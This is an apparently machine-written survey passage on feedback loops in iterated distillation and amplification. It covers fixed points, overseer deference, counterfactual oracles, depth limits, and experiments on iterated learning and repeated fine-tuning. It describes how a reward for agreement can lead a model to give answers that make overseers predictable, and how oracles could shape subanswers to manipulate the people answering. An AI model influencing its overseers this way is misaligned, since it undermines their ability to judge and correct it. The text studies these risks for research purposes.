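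Larger samples make this worse. The split appears at a weight of 0.53 with five answers and at about 0.12 with 101. An overseer who asks the model many times to reduce random mistakes therefore has to give the majority less weight, or the loop will turn a small initial leaning into near certainty.

### Which fixed point plain imitation selects

Plain imitation is a stop-gradient update, so the starting model and the slopes at the fixed points determine where the loop ends, as in the bank example. Imitation errors shift the fixed points and the boundaries between the sets of starting models that lead to each one.

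The errors matter most near a dividing line. In the majority example with w = 0.9, a constant error of +0.01 moves the dividing line from 50 percent to about 47 percent, so a model that starts at 50 percent ends on the yes side. The same error moves the upper end point by only about 1.4 percentage points. With a constant error above about +0.06, the lower fixed points disappear and every starting model ends near yes.

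Christiano and colleagues observe that when a model starts with random answers, an overseer who ignores them is essentially working without a model. The loop then starts from the overseer's unaided answers, and for circular questions it tends toward the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. Heitzig warns that, for oracles, such a sequence can stay near its starting point and never find the other self-consistent answers. If the developer uses a pretrained language model, the loop starts instead from the answers the model already tends to give.

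The overseer's trust will usually grow as the model improves, which changes the slope during training. In the majority example, the loop is stable at 50 percent as long as w stays below 2/3. If the overseer relies on the model more than that, 50 percent becomes unstable, and any small leaning the model has by then decides the outcome. The standard error for a sample of 1,000 answers is 1.6 percentage points, which is already larger than the leaning in the calculation above.

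Christiano defended ordinary imitation in the comments on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a forum post that offered prizes for good questions to put to an oracle. He wrote that the normal procedure gathers data while some version of the model is in use, then searches for the parameters that best predict those data, rather than for parameters that would predict accurately if they were in use. He accepted that it converges to a fixed point and asked why that would be bad, since nothing in the procedure optimizes against human interests. This fits with what he told cousin_it about HCH. Plain imitation selects for neither good nor bad fixed points, so the developer still has to rule out the bad ones.

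### Which fixed point a reward for agreement selects

A developer could instead train the model with a policy gradient, rewarding it when the overseer reads its answer and then gives the same one. The reward then includes the answer's effect on the overseer. In the first illustration with w = 0.95, the overseer agrees with a "yes" 98.5 percent of the time and with a "no" 96.5 percent of the time. The model therefore learns to always say "yes", and the overseer then says "yes" in 98.5 percent of cases instead of 70 percent.

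Part of this exaggeration would occur even if the prediction had no influence on the outcome, because a reward for agreement is not a proper scoring rule. But with a response this strong, a forecaster that maximizes the strictly proper quadratic score also reports 100 percent.

The difference from imitation is clearest for something like cousin_it's universal answer. Suppose the overseer reads one answer from the model and writes the same thing 60 percent of the time if it is a careful answer, but 99 percent of the time if it is a certain slogan. Overseers who haven't read the slogan write it once in 1,000 cases.

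Under plain imitation, the slogan settles at about 9 percent of answers, 90 times the unaided rate. At that share, the 1 percent of the slogan's readers who drop it balance the few other readers who invent it. Under a reward for agreement, the slogan scores 0.99 on average and a careful answer scores 0.6, so a policy gradient makes the slogan more frequent until the model writes little else. Training on this reward favors the answer that makes the overseer most predictable, whether or not it is true or useful.

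Hubinger mentions a milder form of this problem, in which a model that chooses outputs for their consequences might give the person simpler and less useful help, because a person with less information is easier to predict. He would like to verify that the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses outputs by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores their consequences.

In the comments on Armstrong's contest, Hubinger proposed a counterfactual oracle for iterated distillation. When a random draw hides the oracle's answer, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on subquestions. The oracle is then scored on how close its hidden answer is to the person's. Wei Dai worried that the oracle might choose answers to subquestions that make the person's answer to the main question easier to predict.

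Christiano objected that the oracle maximizes its payoff on each question separately, so it gains nothing by helping with another. He added that an oracle that cared about more than the current question could also manipulate an ordinary series of questions. He preferred to ask what training selects, because training won't necessarily find a behavior just because it would earn a high reward. Whether it selects for such help then depends on how the developer assigns rewards. A policy gradient that adds up the scores over a whole tree reinforces a subanswer for making the main answer predictable. Scoring each answer only against its own target avoids this.

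Hubinger considered paying the oracle only if the draw also erased all the answers to subquestions. Dai replied that people would then have to work through the whole tree by hand. In another exchange, about Christiano's post, cousin_it had asked what HCH could achieve with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each answer. Such a tree requires about 1.1 billion working days. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he said most people are less optimistic.

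Hubinger also suggested subtracting the average loss on the other questions in the tree, so that all losses sum to zero and the copies gain nothing by cooperating. He then noted that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the answer being scored. Gradient descent would therefore produce the same updates with or without it.

### Depth limits and the chain of questions

A developer can make any set of questions well-founded by attaching a number to each. An overseer who receives a question numbered 5 may only pass on subquestions numbered 4, and an overseer who receives a question numbered 0 has to answer it alone. The question-number pairs then have a unique fixed point, and six perfect rounds reach it for questions that start at 5.

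In the contract example, the limit removes the second fixed point and so yields a definite verdict, but the verdict may be arbitrary because the reasoning is still circular. If an unaided overseer would say yes to clause 4 and no to clause 9, the verdict on clause 4 is yes when the number is even and no when it is odd.

The limit also works only if the model uses the number. If a network gives nearly the same answer for 4 and 5, it is in effect consulting itself about the same question, and the loop returns. Even with separate answers for every number, errors grow with depth. In the majority example with w = 0.9, a leaning of one point at the bottom becomes about 2.5 points after three levels and 19 after ten. A low limit therefore protects against this growth and the spread of slogans, but it also excludes problems that need long chains of reasoning.

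Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Christiano's post, asked how the recursion ends, since a perfect copy of Hugh would consult the machine whenever Hugh does. The commenter Vaniver answered that Hugh can answer simple questions directly and split up only the complicated ones, whereas passing questions on unchanged would continue the recursion forever without doing any work. Hugh could also pass along the whole chain of questions so far. An overseer who sees that A led to B, B to C and C back to A can then stop and report that this path is making no progress.

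Unlike a bare number, the chain lets the overseer recognize a circle. But the overseer still has to notice it, which is harder when a question comes back in different words. The chain also doesn't stop an endless series of new questions, so it works best with a depth limit. Including the chain makes training harder, because the same question with a different history is a new input that the training data have to cover.

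Kennaway proposed a stricter rule, that Hugh may only ask questions smaller than the one he was given, by some measure that can't decrease forever. This guarantees that every chain of questions ends. The measure is obvious for tasks like repeatedly rearranging numbers, but it is much less clear what "smaller" would mean for a question about a contract. Kennaway also doubted the benefit, since Hugh would get the same answer he would have reached alone, and would get it sooner only if the machine is faster than he is. For Christiano and colleagues, the gain comes from distillation, because the trained model gives in one step an answer that would otherwise take an exponentially large team.

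A weaker rule, which Hubinger used in his oracle proposal, only forbids the overseer from asking the model the question under consideration. This would remove the loop in both deference illustrations, but not in the contract, where each clause leads to the other.

### Consulting only frozen earlier versions

The developer can freeze the current model, let overseers consult only that version, and train its successor on their answers. During that round, the successor's outputs can't affect the targets it is trained on. Even policy-gradient training then can't reward the successor for influencing its targets, provided that nobody later chooses between successors by how well they perform in use.

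Freezing the models does not change the fixed points, though. If imitation is perfect, the sequence of frozen models is the same as the repeated retraining described above, so the majority example still ends at 6 or 94 percent.

The number of rounds acts like a depth limit. If the first model gives no answers, its successor imitates an unaided person, the next imitates a person who consults an unaided person, and so on. If the developer stops after five rounds of perfect imitation, the tree has five levels, even for circular questions.

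Frozen versions also provide natural points at which to inspect the model. Hubinger proposes that the overseer use the model's help to look for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behavior whenever the target model changes. The overseer is then always at least as capable as the targets the new model has learned to imitate. However, if an earlier version already gives a persuasive wrong answer, the overseer consults that same version about whether the answer is wrong.

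The overseer could instead consult a version drawn at random from all earlier ones, which dampens cycles. In the contract example, the first two versions give opposite verdicts. An overseer who draws between them adopts each verdict half the time, so the third version learns to say yes to each clause with probability one half. The loop settles at this probability, which makes its verdict on each clause random.

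### Mixing in unaided human answers

If the developer takes a share h of the training answers from people who have no access to the model, the slope of the response is multiplied by 1 − h. In the first illustration with w = 0.95, a share of 20 percent lowers the slope to 0.76, and an imitation error of one point shifts the result by about 4 points instead of 20. In the majority example with w = 0.9, a share above 26 percent lowers the slope at the middle below 1, and 50 percent becomes the only fixed point.

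Including answers from people without help is the most direct protection against circular answers, because it ties the loop to something the model doesn't influence. It also has the biggest downside, since amplification is meant to answer questions that people can't answer well alone. If a fifth of the training answers to a hard question come from people without help, a perfect imitator gives their answers a fifth of the time. The developer could limit the unaided answers to easy questions, but then they would no longer protect against circular answers to hard ones.

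Some designs do the opposite to save labor. Hubinger notes that the model can replace the human in a fixed fraction of cases, or more often when it is confident, and calls the result effectively the same procedure. If the model's own answer becomes the training target in those cases, the fixed points don't change, but the slope moves closer to 1, so imitation errors accumulate more. For an overseer who gives the model a weight of 0.5, letting the model answer instead 80 percent of the time raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.9. An error of one point then shifts the result by ten points instead of two.

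## Testing a loop, and what experiments have found

A developer who runs iterated distillation usually can't write down how the overseer's answers depend on the model's, but can find out by experiment. The theory suggests changing the answers that overseers read, restarting the loop from other models, and comparing its results with the answers of people who had no help. Published experiments cover only parts of such a loop. Most have no overseer, so they show how models change when they learn from other models but don't test how people react to a model's answers.

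### Measuring how far overseers follow the model

Suppose 2,000 overseers each answer a yes-or-no question after reading one answer from the model, and the developer chooses which answer each overseer reads. In one group of 1,000, 40 percent read a "yes" and 45 percent then answer yes themselves. In the other group, 60 percent read a "yes" and 57 percent answer yes. Increasing the share of overseers who read a "yes" by 20 points has increased the share who answer yes by 12 points, so the slope of the response is 12/20 = 0.6.

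By the formula for accumulated bias, repeated rounds multiply a small constant imitation error by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the response is a straight line, the loop settles at 52.5 percent with no imitation error and at 55 percent with an error of one percentage point.

Comparing the two groups gives a slope with a standard error of about 0.11, so the slope could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.38 to 0.82 and the multiplier from 1.6 to 5.5. The developer can get a much more precise estimate from the same data by recording which answer each overseer read. Across both groups, 1,000 overseers read a "yes" and 1,000 read a "no". The figures above imply that 81 percent of those who read a "yes" and 21 percent of those who read a "no" answered yes themselves. The difference is again 0.6, but its standard error is below 0.02, which narrows the multiplier to between 2.3 and 2.7.

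This shortcut works only if each overseer reads a single answer, because the response is then always a straight line. If overseers read several answers and follow the majority, the response is a curve, so the developer has to test several shares of "yes" answers.

How biased a model is may also affect how closely people follow it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which participants copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased AI system almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. A developer who tests overseers only with absurd answers would therefore underestimate how closely they follow plausible ones.

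Testing one question at a time can also miss a loop that runs through several. In the contract example, overseers decide on clause 4 by reading the model's verdict on clause 9, and decide on clause 9 by reading its verdict on clause 4. Changing the verdict on clause 4 first affects what overseers say about clause 9, then what they say about clause 4 a round later. The developer has to measure both effects and multiply their slopes. If both slopes are 0.6, an error in the verdict on clause 4 comes back after two rounds at 36 percent of its original size.

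### Restarting from other models

If the loop ends at different answers when it starts from different models, it may have several fixed points, or it may just be converging slowly. In the earlier example of an overseer who adopts the model's answer 95 percent of the time, models that start at 20 and 90 percent are still 42 points apart after ten rounds, although there is only one fixed point. The developer can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the gap keeps shrinking.

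*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) gives a way to summarize such restarts. It studies chains of language models in which each model works from the previous model's text. For a given property of the text, it fits a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start. If the line has slope s and intercept I, the chain's attractor is at I/(1 − s) and has strength 1 − s. In a loop with a slope of 0.6 per round, five rounds leave 8 percent of any initial difference, so s is 0.08 and the strength is 0.92.

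A single line can describe only one attractor, though. In the majority example with a weight of 0.9, loops that start at 30, 40, 60 and 70 percent end at about 6, 6, 94 and 94 percent. The line through these points has a slope of 2.6, and the formula places the attractor at 50 percent, but the loop moves away from that answer. An auditor should look at the individual end points before fitting a line.

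Agreement among all the restarts also doesn't prove that there is only one fixed point, because the starting models may share a bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Those built on Meta's Llama initially favored words about agency, such as "accuracy" and "decision", while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about community, such as "neighbors". Further training narrowed the difference in some of them, but in others a clear gap remained after training on more than 630,000 human preferences. If all the starting models come from one family, that family's biases may limit the range the restarts can reach.

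### Comparing with people who had no help

If a model and its overseer drift together, only a comparison with unaided people will reveal it. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) measures bias this way. In the process it describes, people use a model to label new data, such as images, and the model then trains on those labels together with fresh human ones. Bias amplification is the difference between the bias of the model's predictions and that of the original human labels.

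That standard makes sense for a quantity that should keep the value people gave it. In iterated distillation, however, the model should give better answers than unaided people, so a difference may be an improvement. The developer can easily tell on questions whose answers it can check. On others, the measured slope gives a partial answer. Suppose the final model answers yes 10 points more often than unaided people, the slope is 0.6, and each model answers yes one point more often than the overseer it imitated. Accumulated imitation error then explains about 2.5 of the 10 points. The other 7.5 could come from better reasoning, or from overseers' wrong answers that the models imitated accurately.

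### The amplification experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic puzzles. A hand-coded algorithm replaced the human overseer and split each question into subquestions. It could look up simple facts about the puzzle, such as whether two points in a network were connected, and these lookups were always correct.

The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the overseer, depending on the task, while ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers. During training, the overseer consulted a copy of the model whose parameters were averaged over roughly the last 1,000 batches, because this seemed to make training more stable in early experiments.

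Three of the tasks had well-founded questions. One was the repeated rearrangement of numbers described in the previous section. In another, the model had to find the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier variables. In the third, it had to add up the values of all strings that matched a pattern, and each subquestion filled in one of the pattern's blanks.

The shortest-path task was circular. To find the first step on the shortest path from x to y, the overseer asked the model that same question. It then got a second suggestion by either asking again or picking a random neighbor of x, with equal probability. If both suggestions were neighbors of x, it asked the model for their distances to y and kept the closer one. The fifth task, finding the label of a group of connected points, used similar ideas, according to Christiano and colleagues. These two tasks required the most queries,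 24,000 and 20,000, but their subquestions were also more complicated, so circularity may not be the reason.

A small calculation shows why the circular task could still succeed. Suppose x has two neighbors, only one of which is on the shortest path, and the model already knows the distances. If the model suggests the wrong neighbor with probability q, the overseer ends up with the wrong one only if both suggestions are wrong, which has probability

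q × (q/2 + 1/4).

Starting from q = 0.5, three perfect rounds reduce the error to 25, then 9, then 3 percent. The only fixed point is q = 0. If the overseer never tried a random neighbor, the probability would be q², which has a second fixed point at q = 1, so a model that was always wrong would stay wrong.

Of the experiments here, this one is closest in structure to a distillation loop with an overseer. But its overseer is an algorithm that checks whether two points are connected, and it can't be persuaded that they are. Christiano and colleagues say that their results don't show whether people can break down real tasks in this way. Since the models started with random answers, the experiments also don't show whether the loop would recover from a consistent set of wrong ones.

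### Chains of learners who share a prior

In iterated learning, each learner in a chain learns from examples that its predecessor produced, then produces examples for its successor. Cognitive scientists use such chains to study how languages and other parts of culture change. In the Bayesian version, every learner starts with the same prior, a probability for each possible rule, and updates it on the examples. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that if each learner then picks a rule at random according to its updated probabilities, the chance of picking a given rule approaches that rule's prior probability over the generations, whatever the first examples were.

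Suppose rule A produces a "yes" 80 percent of the time and rule B 20 percent. The prior probability of A is 60 percent, and each learner sees two examples. A learner then picks A 81 percent of the time if its predecessor held A, and 29 percent of the time if its predecessor held B. The difference between these, 0.52, is the slope, so the first examples lose about half their influence in every generation. The fixed point is 60 percent, the same as the prior.

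Learners who always pick the more probable rule exaggerate the prior. When they see one "yes" and one "no", the examples favor neither rule, so they pick A, which has the higher prior probability. A learner then picks A 96 percent of the time if the previous learner picked A and 36 percent of the time if the previous learner picked B, and the chain ends up with A 90 percent of the time.

Ren, Guo and colleagues apply this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They state that a chain of learners who pick the most probable rule converges completely to a peak of the prior. Their proof relies on a parallel with expectation-maximization, an algorithm that climbs step by step to such a peak. The two-rule chain levels off at 90 percent instead, because a learner whose predecessor held A still sees two "no" answers 4 percent of the time and then picks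 B. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the drift better than its end point. If a filter between generations removes unsuitable rules, the chain moves to a peak among the rules that remain.

Researchers tested such a loop with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral. Each model saw a few examples of which objects switched on a light, wrote down a rule, and produced new examples for the next model. With five objects there were 243 possible rules. Over about six generations, the models' probabilities concentrated almost entirely on a single rule.

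To create a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence about turning off the screen to the prompt. Models then tended to conclude that this object left the light off. When the examples were weak evidence about the rule, this conclusion became almost certain in the chain in five of six versions of the prompt.

In another test, when nobody checked the rules, the last rule in a chain correctly explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the 8 original examples, depending on the model. The average rose to between 6.5 and 7.7 when an external program tested each proposed rule against those examples. It also rose, but less, when the model checked its own rule.

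The drift also appeared in a less artificial task, in which models invented acronyms and 20 examples passed from each generation to the next. The models came to prefer acronyms that are common words. A chain that started with 4 common words among the 20 examples ended with 94 percent common words, while one that started with 2 reached 44 percent. When the researchers passed on only examples with uncommon words, the final share of common words stayed between 22 and 50 percent.

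None of these chains included a person. In a distillation loop, the filter corresponds to an overseer who checks answers against something the model doesn't influence. An overseer who only finds the predecessor's answers plausible would remove little.

### Repeated fine-tuning on a predecessor's outputs

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a behavioral tendency grows when each model is trained on the previous model's outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They trained an initial model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits. The traits were mystical emotion ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which the model learned from examples of reckless financial advice.

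After each cycle, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100 for both the trait and coherence. The researchers called a trait amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's at some point from the fourth cycle on. They used models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families with up to 70 billion parameters.

| What each model trains on | Where training starts | Usual result | Cost when the trait grew |
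|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's advice to users | Initial model | Trait faded or stayed the same | Repetition, in one case little but emojis |
| Predecessor's documents | Initial model | Trait faded or stayed the same | Much less coherent text |
| Preference for predecessor's answers | Predecessor | Some traits grew reliably | Much shorter sentences, usually little loss of coherence |
| Preference for predecessor's answers | Initial model | Trait mostly stayed the same | Mostly no growth |

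When the training data was advice, whether a trait grew depended on small differences in the setup. The lucky trait grew when the seeded model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40, but with 26 seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Larger training sets preserved traits better but didn't make them grow. With 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted for at least 20 cycles.

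This pattern fits a simple account of copying. Each cycle starts from the initial model, which doesn't have the trait, so anything that training fails to transfer is lost. If every cycle preserved 90 percent of the trait, about half would be left after 6 cycles and 12 percent after 20. A trait that lasts for 20 cycles must therefore transfer almost completely in each one.

For documents, the researchers gave each model a neutral opening, such as a news headline, and trained the next model on the continuations. The trait grew in 12 of 270 trials.

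Roe and colleagues also tried to reproduce cases of growth from the advice experiments. When they kept the seeded model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, it grew in 1 of 170. The second figure probably understates how reproducible growth is, because the retrained model often failed to acquire the trait in the first place. A developer who tests a loop by restarting it should repeat each restart several times with the same starting model, because otherwise an accident of sampling may look like a second fixed point.

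These results are compatible with those on iterated learning, where biases grew, because in both cases the chain moves toward what the model already tends to do. A trait that the experimenters added fades, whereas a preference for common words, learned from the original training data, grows stronger. The agreement isn't complete, since Roe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a political bias grew when GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own articles.

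### When preference training amplifies a trait

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. In the experiments of Roe and colleagues, the preferred answer always came from the predecessor and the rejected one from the initial model, with 40 to 160 pairs per cycle. This imitates users who consistently prefer the latest version.

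When each cycle continued from the predecessor's parameters, the "lucky" and "bliss" traits grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. As long as the predecessor's answers show more of a trait than the rejected answers do, each cycle pushes the model further toward that trait. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of the initial model.

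Restarting each cycle from the initial model almost eliminated the trait's growth. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large data set, and there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. But continuing from the predecessor was not enough by itself to cause growth. The researchers found no clear growth when they trained a single model repeatedly on its own documents, without preferences.

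Roe and colleagues consider repeated preference training the most worrying of their settings, because the model can become much more biased while still seeming to work normally. Coherence scores usually stayed high, although the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth cycle. The researchers recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build directly on each other.

In iterated distillation, starting every model from the same parameters stops a trait from passing through the parameters, but not through the training answers. The bliss trait lasted 20 cycles through the answers alone, and an overseer who repeats what the model says would pass on a wrong verdict in the same way. The experiments include no such overseer, since their preferences follow a fixed rule and nobody reads the answers before expressing a preference.

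Ren and colleagues come a little closer with a judge that reads each answer. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in rounds of DPO. The model wrote several answers to each question, the judge, another language model, ranked them by helpfulness, and the best and worst became a training pair. The answers grew steadily longer, and became far longer than those of a model trained on human preferences without repeated rounds. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth and kept the answers helpful, but too strong an instruction made them much less helpful. The judge's standards stayed the same, whereas a human overseer's might shift toward the answers they keep reading.

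### Keeping human data in the loop

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can happen when generative models train repeatedly on their own outputs. It can happen even if every model imitates its predecessor without bias. Suppose people are evenly divided on a question and each model learns from 100 answers by its predecessor. Chance moves the share of "yes" answers by about 5 points in the first round, and later rounds don't tend to reverse the change. If we measure variety as p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" answers, it falls by 1 percent per round on average, so half is gone after about 69 rounds. Eventually the model always gives the same answer.

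Fresh human answers prevent this. If 10 of the 100 answers in every round come from people, the share keeps fluctuating around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. *LLM Biases* (2026) analyzes retraining on a mixture of independent human judgments and copied answers. Roe and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which mixing in real data prevented collapse.

Human data can keep a loop stable without making its outputs correct. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) studies models that train on a growing collection of real and generated data. If the real data have a fixed bias, the models converge to the biased distribution as fast as they would converge to the true one with unbiased data. In a distillation loop, answers from unaided people would likewise lead the model to repeat those people's mistakes.

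People often choose among a model's outputs instead of writing the training data themselves. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) analyze this mathematically in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. In each round, the model generates K candidates and a person picks one, favoring those with a higher reward. People's tastes differ, and their choices are partly random. The next model is trained on the chosen candidates, mixed with a share α of reference data that stay the same in every round.

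Without reference data, the model eventually gives only the answers with the highest average appeal, in the same relative proportions as the first model. Small changes in people's preferences can reverse the result. Suppose people compare very many candidates at a time, and each candidate is one of two answers, X or Y. If X is 10 percent more attractive, each round multiplies the odds of X over Y by 1.1. A model that starts with equal shares gives X 99 percent of the time after 49 rounds. If Y were 10 percent more attractive instead, Y would reach 99 percent in the same number of rounds.

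A fixed share of reference data makes the outcome far less sensitive. If 20 percent of the training data is always split equally between X and Y, the model settles at 59 percent X when X is more attractive and 41 percent X when Y is.

For a finite number of candidates, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop has a single fixed point if α is greater than (K − 1)/K. Each round then multiplies the distance to it by at most K(1 − α). More than 50 percent reference data is therefore enough when choosing between two candidates, and more than 90 percent is enough when choosing among ten. What happens below these shares remains an open question. The condition also limits how far errors in the rewards can move the result. With two candidates and 75 percent reference data, changing every reward by up to 0.1 moves the probability of any set of answers by at most 2.5 percentage points, however long the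 training lasts.

The analysis includes people in every round, but their preferences don't depend on the answers they have seen, so it covers selection by an overseer but not deference. It contains no experiments.

### Earlier versions as teachers

Some recent methods train a model on signals from a version of itself. *LoOPSD* (2026) builds a stronger teacher from the current model by running some of its layers more than once. A student with the normal sequence of layers learns to match the teacher's predictions and becomes the starting point for the next round. The method resembles amplification followed by distillation, but extra computation replaces the overseer. Training stops when tests on validation data no longer show a useful way to repeat layers, or after a preset number of rounds. Without such tests, a developer would have no comparable sign that further rounds had stopped helping.

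*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior. The model acts both as an assistant that responds to users and as an observer that predicts what the assistant will do. In one task, the observer picks the assistant's response from a set that includes plausible alternatives four other models wrote. The correct answers come from the assistant as it was before training.

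Because both roles use the same parameters, training the observer also changes the assistant. The prediction therefore affects what it predicts, even though nobody reads it. If the assistant drifted, the observer could learn to describe an assistant that no longer exists, so the researchers also train the assistant to keep responding as the original did. This reverses the usual problem of iterated distillation, because the training answers stay fixed and the developer has to keep the model from moving away from them.
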